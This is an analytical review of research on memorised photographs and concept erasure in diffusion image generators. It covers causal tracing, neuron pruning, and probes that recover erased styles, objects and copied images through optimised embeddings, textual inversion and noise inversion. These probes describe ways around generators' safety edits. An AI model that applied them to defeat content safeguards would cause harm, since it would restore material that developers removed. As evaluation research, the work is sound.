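Causal tracing tests which layers carry a piece of information from the prompt to the picture. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models. It compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the generator draws a prompt such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh" as usual.
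2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If restoring one layer's activations brings the style back, those activations were enough to produce it. Basu and colleagues tested each of the 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's denoising network with prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions, and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt.

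Many layers could restore the missing content, and which layers did so depended on the kind of content. The first self-attention layer, in which locations in the image exchange information, restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Only its first self-attention layer mattered, and only at the last word of the corrupted phrase. Basu and colleagues therefore edited one matrix in that layer, choosing the new matrix $W$ that minimises

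$$\sum_i \lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the matrix's input for the phrase being changed, $v_i$ is its output for the replacement phrase, and $W_0$ is the original matrix. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small. A formula gives the answer directly, so an edit takes less than a second. Such edits removed the styles of 50 artists and made prompts for the president of the US produce Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. Removing Van Gogh's style did not damage Monet's. The same kind of edit in any of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect.

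The edit changes the text embedding that the words "Van Gogh" produce but leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network can still generate images in Van Gogh's style if it receives a suitable embedding. Causal tracing copies activations, not weights, so a layer that only passes information on can score as well in the test as one that stores it.

A follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), reports that causal tracing worked less well on the newer generators Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. The paper's alternative method, LocoGen, identified places in the denoising network that control such content across several models. For some styles, the researchers could narrow this down to a small set of neurons and edit the style by switching them off. Styles may therefore be more localised in the denoising network than the first study suggested.

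### Neurons that trigger a memorised photograph

It is easier to check whether a generator has lost a memorised photograph than whether it has lost a style, because there is an original to compare with. Researchers often use SSCD for this, a neural network designed to detect copied images. It turns each image into a list of numbers and compares two lists $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{SSCD}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

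Identical images score 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as a copy. The score detects template memorisation poorly because only part of the image matches the original. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, images from template-memorised captions averaged 0.17 against their originals, the same as images from ordinary captions. The clearest results therefore concern verbatim copies.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for each copied training image. Their method, NeMo, relies on two signs of memorisation. A memorised caption activates some neurons unusually strongly, and it makes the generator's first noise predictions similar even when the starting noise differs.

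NeMo searches for memorisation neurons in the layers that produce the values in cross-attention. It first switches off the neurons whose activations are furthest from their normal range, then switches off more until the noise predictions are no longer unusually similar, the similarity being its sign of memorisation. It then switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps a neuron as a candidate only if the similarity returns when that neuron is switched on.

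For half of the verbatim-memorised captions, the list contained four neurons or fewer, and for 28 it contained only one. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim-memorised captions. Switching off the listed neurons reduced the typical SSCD score from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Hintersdorf and colleagues could switch off up to 750 of these neurons without noticeably harming other pictures.

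A single neuron cannot contain a detailed photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Their abstract makes the much stronger claim that single neurons are responsible for memorising particular images.

### Weights shared by many photographs

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, proposed that memorised pictures have a common address. They searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5, which process each location in the image separately, and scored weights with Wanda, a method for deciding which weights to prune. The score of a weight is

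$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert Z_j\rVert$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $Z_j$ lists the activations it multiplies across a set of prompts. Suppose a weight of 0.2 receives activations of 3 and 4 from two prompts. The length of that list is 5, so the score is 1. A weight of 0.9 that receives 0.3 and 0.4 scores only 0.45. The smaller weight contributes more because its inputs are much larger.

For each of ten groups of ten memorised captions, Chavhan and colleagues took the top 1% of weights in each row of a matrix and kept those that scored higher for the captions than for an empty prompt. The ten sets of weights largely overlapped, especially in the early and late parts of the network. Pruning the weights found with one group also reduced copying for memorised captions outside that group, which would be surprising if each photograph were stored in a separate place.

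In another experiment, the generator was trained further on a set in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An extraction attack recovered eight of those 100 images before pruning and none afterward.

The comparison with an empty prompt leaves some doubt about what the shared weights do. A weight can score higher for a memorised caption just because it responds to text, and any two groups of captions would share such weights. Comparing memorised captions with ordinary ones would better identify weights specific to memorisation.

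### Testing whether pruned photographs are gone

NeMo and Wanda stop a memorised caption from producing its photograph. Kowalczuk and colleagues asked whether some other input could still produce it. They used the 500 memorised captions known for Stable Diffusion v1.4, but their main results cover the 112 images that the model memorised verbatim.

Their test, DoRI, runs a 50-step gradient search for a text embedding that makes the pruned model produce the memorised photograph. They then generated ten pictures from different starting noise and counted the photograph as still present if at least one picture scored above 0.7 on SSCD. They repeated the test on Stable Diffusion v2.0 with 32 memorised images.

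| Model and pruning method | Still reproduced with original captions | Still reproduced with optimised embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

These percentages would mean little without a control, because an optimised embedding can make the generator produce almost any image. DoRI adjusts all 59,136 numbers in the text embedding, far more than the 768 that textual inversion adjusts or the 16,384 that make up the compressed image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 steps on 100 ordinary photographs, the generator reproduced all of them.

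The evidence for memorisation is how quickly the search succeeds. The search recovered only 2% of ordinary images after 50 steps and 25% after 150. Reliably reproducing an ordinary image took about 500 steps, and even images that the generator had itself drawn from ordinary captions took about 200. After pruning with NeMo, a single step recovered 73% of the memorised photographs. The test therefore measures how easily the model can be made to produce an image, and the 50-step limit is a practical cut-off between memorised images and the rest.

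More pruning either left the photographs recoverable or badly damaged the generator. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied NeMo five times, each time to the new embeddings that had got around the previous round, and the search still recovered 99% of the photographs. Using Wanda to prune 10% of the weights instead of 1% reduced the recovery rate to 1%, but FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ as a group from real ones, rose from 16.9 to 37.3. Reworded captions about the same subjects also gave worse pictures, so some of the pruned weights had helped to draw those subjects in general.

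### Many triggers for one photograph

Kowalczuk and colleagues then investigated why pruning had failed. They chose one memorised photograph and searched for text embeddings that would produce it, starting from 100 random points in the embedding space. All 100 searches succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were further apart than the starting points. Starting from the embeddings of 100 unrelated captions also worked. The original caption is therefore only one of many inputs that produce the photograph, and the others still work when it is blocked.

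They also compared the activations that these 100 embeddings produced from the same starting noise. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, the activations differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised photographs. This makes it hard to find the photograph's weights from the activations that one caption produces. But the comparison used average distances over whole layers at the first denoising step. Theiss and colleagues showed that such distances can mostly reflect activations with no effect on the output, so all the embeddings could still share a few important neurons.

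Finally, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo and Wanda on each trigger and compared the weights each method selected for different triggers. They divided the number of weights selected for both triggers by the number selected for either. For Wanda, the result was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the higher figures are misleading because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which they counted as perfect agreement. The two methods also differed in which layers they identified as important, with Wanda selecting weights throughout the network. This difference is less informative because the methods examine different kinds of layers and could not have selected the same weights.

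An overlap below 0.6 can still be large. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005, so an overlap of 0.5 would be about 100 times what chance would give. The triggers for one photograph probably have many weights in common. However, the selections for different memorised photographs overlapped about as much, so these shared weights are not specific to any one photograph. This is consistent with the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found between groups of captions, but not with their conclusion that pruning the shared weights deletes the photographs.

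### Removing photographs by retraining

Kowalczuk and colleagues removed most of the memorised photographs by further training all the generator's weights. They first used a pruned model to generate substitutes that had the same subject and style as a memorised photograph but were not copies. They then searched for embeddings that triggered the photograph and trained the generator to produce the substitutes from them instead. Training on ordinary captioned pictures at the same time preserved the generator's other abilities.

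After five passes through the memorised images, the 50-step search recovered 2% of them in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 6% in v2.0. v1.4's FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, although quality fell somewhat on other tests. The procedure takes about two and a half hours for 112 images on one graphics card.

A 100-step search from random starting points still recovered 29% of the photographs from the retrained v1.4. By comparison, a search of the same length recovered 8% of ordinary images from the original model when it started from the images' own captions. Using longer searches during the retraining reduced the 29% to 5%. Whether a photograph counts as removed therefore depends partly on how thorough the search is.

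The success of this method only weakly supports Kowalczuk and colleagues' view that memorisation is spread across the whole model, because changing every weight would also remove a photograph stored in one place. They also cite the failure of training with LoRA adapters, but the adapters restricted the kind of change more than its location, since they were attached to all the fully connected layers and, in a second attempt, to the convolutional layers as well. A more direct test would be to retrain one part of the network at a time and see which parts are enough to remove the photograph.

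### Local triggers and stored pictures

The results for NeMo and DoRI fit together if a caption triggers a photograph through a few identifiable neurons, but the photograph itself is not stored in one place. Suppose the later layers of a generator reproduce a certain photograph whenever the activations of neurons A and B add up to more than 1. The original caption gives A an activation of 2 and B an activation of 0. Switching off A stops the copying, so a researcher who tests only this caption will conclude that A holds the photograph. But an embedding that gives B an activation of 2 still produces the photograph with A off. Lashley's rats may have coped with their injuries similarly, by using another sense to find their way through the maze.

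This doesn't prove that the photograph is spread over the whole network. All the triggers lead to the same picture, so their paths must meet somewhere, and the weights that matter after that point could still form a compact group. NeMo and Wanda would miss such a group if it lay outside the layers they search, and Kowalczuk and colleagues accept that other parts of the model may show signs of locality. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off neurons in the convolutional layers, but this did not stop the copying. The group is therefore less likely to be in those layers, but nobody has ruled out the other possible locations.

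The evidence also comes from old models, because newer ones have no comparable public list of memorised captions. Even for Stable Diffusion v2.0, Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised captions, and Kowalczuk and colleagues had only 32 images. A photograph that appears thousands of times in the training data may have more triggers than one that appears twice, so the results may not apply to photographs repeated less often.

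Pruning may still be enough for a generator that accepts only typed prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing automated method that searches for text prompts instead of embeddings, and it recovered no memorised photographs after pruning with NeMo or Wanda. But anyone who downloads the weights can skip the text encoder and supply an embedding directly.

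## What a probe result proves, and what a failed probe does not

NeMo's pruning seemed mostly successful when tested with the original captions alone, but a gradient search brought back almost all the memorised photographs. Concept erasure raises the same difficulty for whole subjects and styles. It is a good test case for probing because the investigator knows which concept to look for and that the generator could draw it before the edit.

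### Two accounts of a missing church

If a developer has erased churches from a generator, a request for a church usually returns a coherent picture of something else. Generators also return coherent pictures for meaningless strings such as "asdf hjasfk", so the word "church" may now be meaningless to the edited model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, question whether such a picture shows that the model has lost the concept, and give two accounts of what the edit may have done.

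One account is avoidance, in which the edit changes what the prompt leads the model to draw. The word "church" now produces a street or a meadow, but the model could still draw a church if something else guided it there. The other account is destruction, in which the edit makes the model unlikely to draw a church however it is guided.

If an edit works by avoidance, some other input should still produce churches, and the substitutes should vary because nothing specific has replaced the church. If it works by destruction, other inputs should fail too. The prompt would still steer the model towards churches, so the model should produce the nearest thing it can draw, perhaps the same kind of building every time. Destruction should also damage related concepts more.

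Lu and colleagues tested seven ways of editing Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their targets were ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a tench (a freshwater fish), and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. Five of the edits show the range:

- UCE uses a formula to change the cross-attention matrices through which the prompt enters the picture.
- RECE repeats a formula edit of this kind, each time removing text embeddings that still produce the concept.
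- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model to resist them.
- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on pictures of the concept, so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in them.

### What the probes recovered

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last row instead covers the concepts that the edit should have left alone, so a high number there is good.

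| Probe | UCE | RECE | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Automated prompt search | 26.8 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Extra noise at every step | 21.9 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Finishing an image after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Finishing an image after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
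| Other concepts, plain prompt | 75.0 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

For the two rows about finishing an image, the unedited model drew the first steps and the edited model did the rest.

With plain prompts, all five edits look successful and differ little. With textual inversion, UCE goes from 4.4% to 71.2%, which fits avoidance, while gradient ascent stays at 0.6%, which fits destruction. STEREO is harder to place because it had the best score with plain prompts and held textual inversion to 6.3%, but drew the concept in 21.2% of pictures when the unedited model ran the first ten steps. Lu and colleagues accept that some edits don't fit neatly into either account.

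The substitutes also differed roughly as predicted. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one alternative, while two versions of ESD, an edit that fine-tunes the model, produced more varied pictures. This evidence is weaker because an edit that works by avoidance can also produce the same alternative each time.

The more resistant edits did more damage to the model's other abilities. The unedited model's pictures of the test concepts were recognisable 78% of the time. For concepts that nobody had tried to erase, UCE kept the rate at 75.0%, but STEREO and gradient ascent reduced it to about 52%. A general loss of skill may therefore explain some of gradient ascent's resistance, but it can't explain most of it, because the model still drew other concepts recognisably about half the time and never exceeded 6.5% for the erased one on the probes in the table.

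The extra-noise probe's scores can't be compared with the success rate for a single picture, because the probe made 24 versions of each picture and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If each version had only a 1% chance of showing a church, and CLIP always picked out a church when there was one, the probe would still succeed 21% of the time.

The other is inpainting, in which the model fills a hole in a picture of the erased concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 69.1% of the results for UCE and 61.7% for gradient ascent. These percentages seem to contradict the table, but they overstate recovery because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the 81% outside the hole (the hole was 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture). It could have recognised many churches from that part alone. Filling the hole with plain grey and running the classifier again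 would show how many.

Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to compare only the filled area with the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. The edits look much more effective on this measure.

### Finding a concept or supplying it

When a probe recovers an erased concept, such as a church, the model may have retained the concept, or the probe may have supplied it. Lu and colleagues trained each textual-inversion vector on 100 pictures of the erased concept for 3,000 steps, whereas *An Image is Worth One Word*, which introduced the method, needed only a handful of pictures. A probe that has the model fill a hole in a photograph of a church gives it most of the church. A probe that has the model finish a picture after the unedited model has worked on it for ten steps may give it an image that already contains the outline of a church.

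One success is enough to prove that the edited model can draw a church with the right input. A developer who is about to publish the weights may not need to know more, since anyone could supply that input once the weights are public. To support the stronger claim that the model retained what it had learned about churches, the investigator needs to know how often the probe would succeed with a model that had never learned about them.

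A successful probe, such as a picture of a church, is good evidence that an edited model kept a concept only if the probe rarely succeeds with models that lack it. Suppose the model is equally likely, before the test, to have kept or lost the concept, and the probe succeeds with 70% of models that have kept it. If it also succeeds with 10% of models that lack the concept, a success raises the probability that this model kept it from 50% to 88%. If it succeeds with 65% of models that lack the concept, the probability rises only to 52%.

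The ideal control would be a second Stable Diffusion trained on the same data without any churches, which is expensive. Investigators use cheaper safeguards.

The most basic condition for a probe is that the model's weights stay frozen. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) instead restored erased concepts by fine-tuning the edited model on examples of them, and took the recovery as a sign that the concepts had never been removed. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so recovery supports that conclusion only if the model relearns an erased concept clearly faster than it learns an unfamiliar one.

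Keeping the weights frozen is not enough to show that the model memorised an image, since textual inversion also works for objects the model never saw. The investigator also has to limit the search. Kowalczuk and colleagues could treat a photograph recovered within 50 steps as memorised because they had found that ordinary photographs took about 500. Lu and colleagues used 3,000 steps but made no such comparison.

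Running the same probe on several edited models helps a little. Textual inversion recovered the church from models edited with UCE but not from those edited with gradient ascent, so the 100 pictures aren't enough to make every generator draw a church. But a model edited with gradient ascent is a poor substitute for one that never saw a church, because the editing trains it to do badly on churches in particular. That may make churches harder for it to draw than something merely unfamiliar.

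Another control checks whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that became stronger in the original model when a prompt named the concept. They added these directions to the edited model's activations while it generated scenes that hadn't been used to find the directions. For comparison, they added equally strong combinations of randomly chosen features.

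After erasure with UCE, the selected directions brought back a bicycle in every test picture and a cat in 76%, while the random ones brought back neither. With another edit, SDErasure, the bicycle returned in 81% of pictures with the selected directions and in 44% with the random ones. Without the random directions as a control, the full 81% would have seemed to be due to the selected directions.

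These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which layers to change and reported whichever did better on the test pictures. Some of the recovered pictures showed only an object's texture or some of its parts. The random control doesn't settle whether the probe found the concept, since the directions came from the original model, which could generate bicycles. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may have built the bicycle from the information they supplied.

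### Pictures from an untrained network

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a probe can produce the result it is testing for. Its probe uses no text. The researchers start with a picture of the erased concept and work backwards through the denoising steps, with an empty prompt, to find starting noise from which the edited model would draw that picture. They then run the model forwards from this noise and check whether a classifier recognises the concept.

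One test applied the method to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any picture. Two earlier forms of the probe still produced pictures that the classifier labeled as Van Gogh's style, in 48% and 60% of cases respectively. This can happen because the starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture. A search that can set all of them freely can encode the picture in the noise itself, and the network only has to pass it along.

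Xiang and colleagues found that the hidden pictures gave themselves away by their energy, the sum of the squares of the numbers in the noised image $z_t$. Noise normally changes this sum in a predictable way. For a compressed image $z_0$ with $D$ numbers, the expected value at step $t$ is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

and the typical deviation from it is

$$s_t=\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2}$$

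Suppose the clean image has an energy of 10,000. With $D$ at 16,384 and $\bar\alpha_t$ at 0.5, the expected energy is 13,192 and the typical deviation is about 135. In the random network, the energy fell far below its expected value. TINA+ therefore adds a penalty whenever the energy is more than ten typical deviations below the expected value, or below about 11,840 in this example. It also skips the earliest part of the backward search, where small errors have large effects. With both changes, the random network's success rate on Van Gogh fell to 0%.

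TINA+ still often recovered erased concepts from edited models. After erasure with STEREO, it recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases, a tench in 66% and a church in 78%. A form of textual inversion recovered Van Gogh's style in only 4% of cases and the tench in 2%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that STEREO and similar edits cut the link between words and pictures but leave the visual knowledge in place.

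Their control doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a network with random weights hasn't learned what edges, faces or fields look like, let alone Van Gogh's paintings. A generator trained without any pictures of tench would still have learned what fins, scales and water look like, and might reproduce a given picture of a tench quite well from suitable noise. People routinely use inversion to edit their own photographs, which were not in the model's training data. The energy test would not rule this out either, since it measures only the overall size of the numbers, which stays the same if they are rearranged.

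The results for churches give another reason for doubt. An automated prompt search recovered churches in 4% to 98% of cases, depending on which of eight edits the model had undergone. TINA+ scored between 90% and 94% for seven of the eight, and 78% for STEREO. Perhaps all these edits leave the model's knowledge of churches almost untouched, as Xiang and colleagues believe. But we would also expect similar scores if most of the church came from the target picture. Testing a trained model on objects missing from its training data would help decide between these explanations.

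### Probing video generators

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, applied a version of textual inversion to video generators. With the weights frozen, they learned up to five invented words for each erased object from 20 short clips. Their search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat z_0(v,t)-z_0\rVert^2$$

where $v$ stands for the invented words, $z_0$ is a compressed clip and $\hat z_0$ is the model's estimate of that clip from its noised version $z_t$. The first term is the usual noise error. The second is there because a search for "dog" could reduce the noise error just by learning the grass and leashes that often appear with dogs. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

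They tested ten objects on CogVideoX-2B, a video generator. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the objects in its videos 56.2% of the time. People also rated whether they could see the object, and gave the original model an average score of 1.34.

| Erasure method | Changes the weights | Recognised before probing | Recognised after probing | Human score before | Human score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
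| NegPrompt | No | 25.0% | 35.0% | 1.215 | 0.835 |
| SAFREE | No | 14.5% | 19.5% | 0.660 | 0.790 |
| T2VUnlearning | Yes | 7.4% | 10.3% | 0.695 | 0.515 |

Xie and colleagues argue that anything the probe recovers must already have been in the frozen weights. This goes too far, because the invented words also carry information from the clips, which the original model made. One of their checks partly answers this objection. In a test with a different kind of content, starting the search from the concept's own word raised the concept's rate from 19.6% to 28.9%, but starting from random numbers gave 19.4%. If the clips alone could supply the content, the random start should have worked too.

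The evidence that objects came back is still weak. Of the three methods, only T2VUnlearning changes the weights, so only it could have removed anything from them, and there the gain was less than three percentage points. The human scores fell for two of the three methods, even though the classifier detected more objects each time. Xie and colleagues point out that automatic measures and human judgements often disagree. The classifier may also have been responding to fragments that people did not accept as a church or a golf ball.

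Video outputs are also harder to check because an object can be missing from the opening frames and appear later. In the graphs for an erased parachute, detections came and went during the clip, so an investigator who looked at a single frame could easily have missed the parachute.

### Five hundred pictures without a church

Some investigators don't search for special inputs and simply count. Suppose one of them generates 500 pictures from prompts for a church and finds no church in any of them. If the model draws a church with probability $p$ each time, the chance of $n$ misses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

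$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded up from 2.996. For 500 pictures, $p$ is about 3/500, or 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.6% or higher, 500 misses in a row would happen at most about 5% of the time, so the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) used this method with 1,500 pictures for each edited model, which lowers the bound to 0.2%. After erasure with RECE, for example, none of the 1,500 pictures showed a golf ball.

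The bound falls slowly as more pictures are made. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million pictures, or about 69 days at two seconds each. Such small rates can matter, since OpenAI's users generate so many pictures that one unwanted picture in a million would come to 4,000 a week. Testing many concepts also makes a mistake more likely. If a model still drew each of 20 erased objects 0.6% of the time, an investigator who made 500 pictures of each would, on average, wrongly conclude that one of them was gone.

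"No church" also means only that the classifier recognised none. If it misses a fifth of churches, the bound rises from 0.6% to 0.75%.

The most important limit is that the bound applies only to the prompts the investigator sampled from. Five hundred pictures made from the single prompt "a photo of a church" provide no bound for "a village wedding". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly argues that an edit that removes "vehicle" should also remove "car" and "red car", so an evaluation has to try those too.

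Zhu tested Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a generator away from unsafe pictures at each step without changing its weights. The unwanted content appeared in 14.1% of pictures with one standard set of prompts and in 85.5%, about six times as many, with a more direct set. Testing with only the standard set would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the unwanted content can appear.

Counts can also differ widely between copies edited by the same method. Zhu found churches in 85.9% of pictures after erasure with UCE (and 7.0% after RECE), while Lu and colleagues' average for UCE with plain prompts was 4.4%. The studies used different settings, prompts and concepts, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither figure describes UCE in general.

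A count also applies only to the weights file that the investigator tested. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes a model from which researchers had erased the concept of cars. After fine-tuning, the model produced a car when they asked for "A photo of an airplane". A test that used only prompts about cars would have missed it.

### Triggers too rare to sample

Some inputs that produce an erased concept are so unusual that no realistic sample would include them. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows 125 trillion three-piece prompts. If only one of those prompts produced a church, a random sample of 500 would have about four chances in a trillion of including it. Invented embeddings would never appear in such a sample, because nobody can type them. A gradient search can still find these inputs, because each step moves towards the target. UCE's results of 4.4% with plain prompts and 71.2%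 with textual inversion can therefore both be accurate.

Zhu has proposed a way to study events that are too rare to count. The method measures the smallest push that makes the denoising process end in a picture of the concept. In theory, the size of this push, called the barrier, is

$$\mathcal{B}=-\ln P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model would produce the concept without a push. A probability of one in a thousand gives a barrier of 6.9, and one in a million gives 13.8.

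The barrier is useful for ranking edits. Zhu compared pairs of edits that targeted the same concept, and in all 18 comparisons the edit with the higher barrier produced the concept less often. Eleven comparisons involved Safe Latent Diffusion, which was easy to rank because it had so little effect, but the other seven showed the same pattern.

The barrier can't be converted back into a probability, though. Zhu estimated a barrier of 286 for a model from which UCE had erased petrol pumps, which would mean that the model practically never draws one. It drew one in 26% of pictures, which corresponds to a barrier of only 1.3 under the formula. A longer search lowered the estimate only to 152. Zhu therefore claims only that the ranking is reliable, and a high barrier doesn't prove that a concept is gone.

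### Why a failed search is inconclusive

One picture of a church proves that some input makes the generator produce one. An investigator who fails to find a church hasn't proved that no input does, because that would require ruling out every input. The theorem by Sarangi and colleagues about finite sets of test inputs is no practical help, since Stable Diffusion would require about 1.7 billion test inputs.

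Xie and colleagues accordingly treat a failure of their own probe as inconclusive. It shows that searching for new words did not work on the model, but other methods still might. In their tests, CogVideoX-2B drew a recognisable tench in 36.2% of its videos. With SAFREE switched on, the rate was 0.3% both before and after probing. SAFREE only adjusts the computation while the model runs, so every weight that had drawn the tench was still there. An investigator who did not know how SAFREE worked could have concluded that the tench was gone from the weights.

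A search can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. It may begin in the wrong place, as PROBE did with a random start, or look in the wrong part of the system. Lu and colleagues used extra noise to recover pictures of churches from models edited with STEREO and gradient ascent, after textual inversion and the prompt search had both failed.

Shi and colleagues likewise limit a negative result to the direction they tested and the strength at which they added it, and their results for painters suggest why. Monet's style did not return after any of the six edits they studied, but Seurat's returned in 55% to 94% of pictures after each of the five edits for which they tested it. The probe or the classifier was probably worse at Monet, since such different edits are unlikely to have all destroyed his style and spared Seurat's. The classifier had recognised Monet's style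 in only 47% of the original model's pictures, compared with 84% for Seurat's.

A failed probe can count as evidence that a model has lost a concept if the investigator has shown that the same probe succeeds when the concept is present. If a probe misses the concept in 30% of models that have kept it and in 90% of those that have lost it, one failure reduces the probability that the model kept the concept from 50% to 25%. A second, different probe with the same error rates would reduce it to 10% if it also failed, provided the two don't tend to fail on the same models. That condition is hard to meet because most current probes work through the text embedding, so an edit that blocks one may well block the others.

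## Whether the weights contain copies of the training images

Even when a generator returns a near-exact copy of a photograph, it is hard to say whether the weights contain the photograph. Judges in London and Munich have ruled on questions of this kind, because a company that distributes a file containing other people's work may be distributing copies of that work.

### Dividing the file by the number of images

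AI companies often reply that a model is far too small to contain its training data. The 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion's denoising network take up four bytes each, which makes a file of 3.44 gigabytes. The space available per image depends on which images one counts:

| Images counted | Number | Division | Bytes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, according to Nasr and colleagues | 160 million | 3.44 billion ÷ 160 million | 21.5 |
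| Collection on which the developers started training | 2.3 billion | 3.44 billion ÷ 2.3 billion | 1.5 |
| LAION-5B, the larger collection it belongs to | 5.85 billion | 3.44 billion ÷ 5.85 billion | 0.6 |

One byte has 256 possible values, so it can distinguish at most 256 pictures. A crude thumbnail takes about 1,000 bytes, and thumbnails of all 2.3 billion pictures would fill almost 700 files of this size. Even the most generous count, 21.5 bytes per picture, leaves room for little more than a short caption.

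Professor Brox, an expert witness in the London case, made a version of this argument. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), he compared the 3.44 gigabytes with the 220 terabytes that LAION-5B takes up when downloaded, and concluded that the weights cannot store all the training images.

That conclusion is right for the images as a whole, but the weights could still have room for copies of a few. By Brox's figures, a downloaded picture averages about 38 kilobytes, so a hundred of them would take up 3.8 megabytes, or about 0.1% of the weights file. An average of one byte per image could mean thousands of bytes for a few images and almost none for the rest.

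Training is also likely to store some images more fully than others. A picture that appears a thousand times in the training data shifts the weights a thousand times as often as one that appears once, whose effect can be outweighed by the other pictures in its batch. A network that has learned what faces and studio backgrounds look like can also reproduce a particular portrait by recording only how it differs from a typical one, which takes less space than recording the whole picture.

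### Searching for copies

Nasr and colleagues looked for such exceptions in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They expected to find most of them among repeated images, but comparing 160 million images with one another pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP to turn each image into a list of 512 numbers. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their lists were very similar. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in total.

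A caption was suspicious if it kept producing nearly the same picture. Measuring the distance between whole pictures gave false alarms, for example when two different pictures both had a grey background. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the two corresponding tiles that differed most.

They found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within a distance of 0.15. They also looked through the thousand most suspicious pictures by eye and found 13 more near-copies that had missed this cut-off. That would make 107, although they give the total as 109. Many of the matches were much closer than 0.15, and the ones they printed were all within 0.05. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

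About one in 3,200 of the captions most likely to produce a copy did so. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training set. Nasr and colleagues admit that this finding overstates the role of repetition, because they searched only among repeated images. Of the copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit notice restricting their use.

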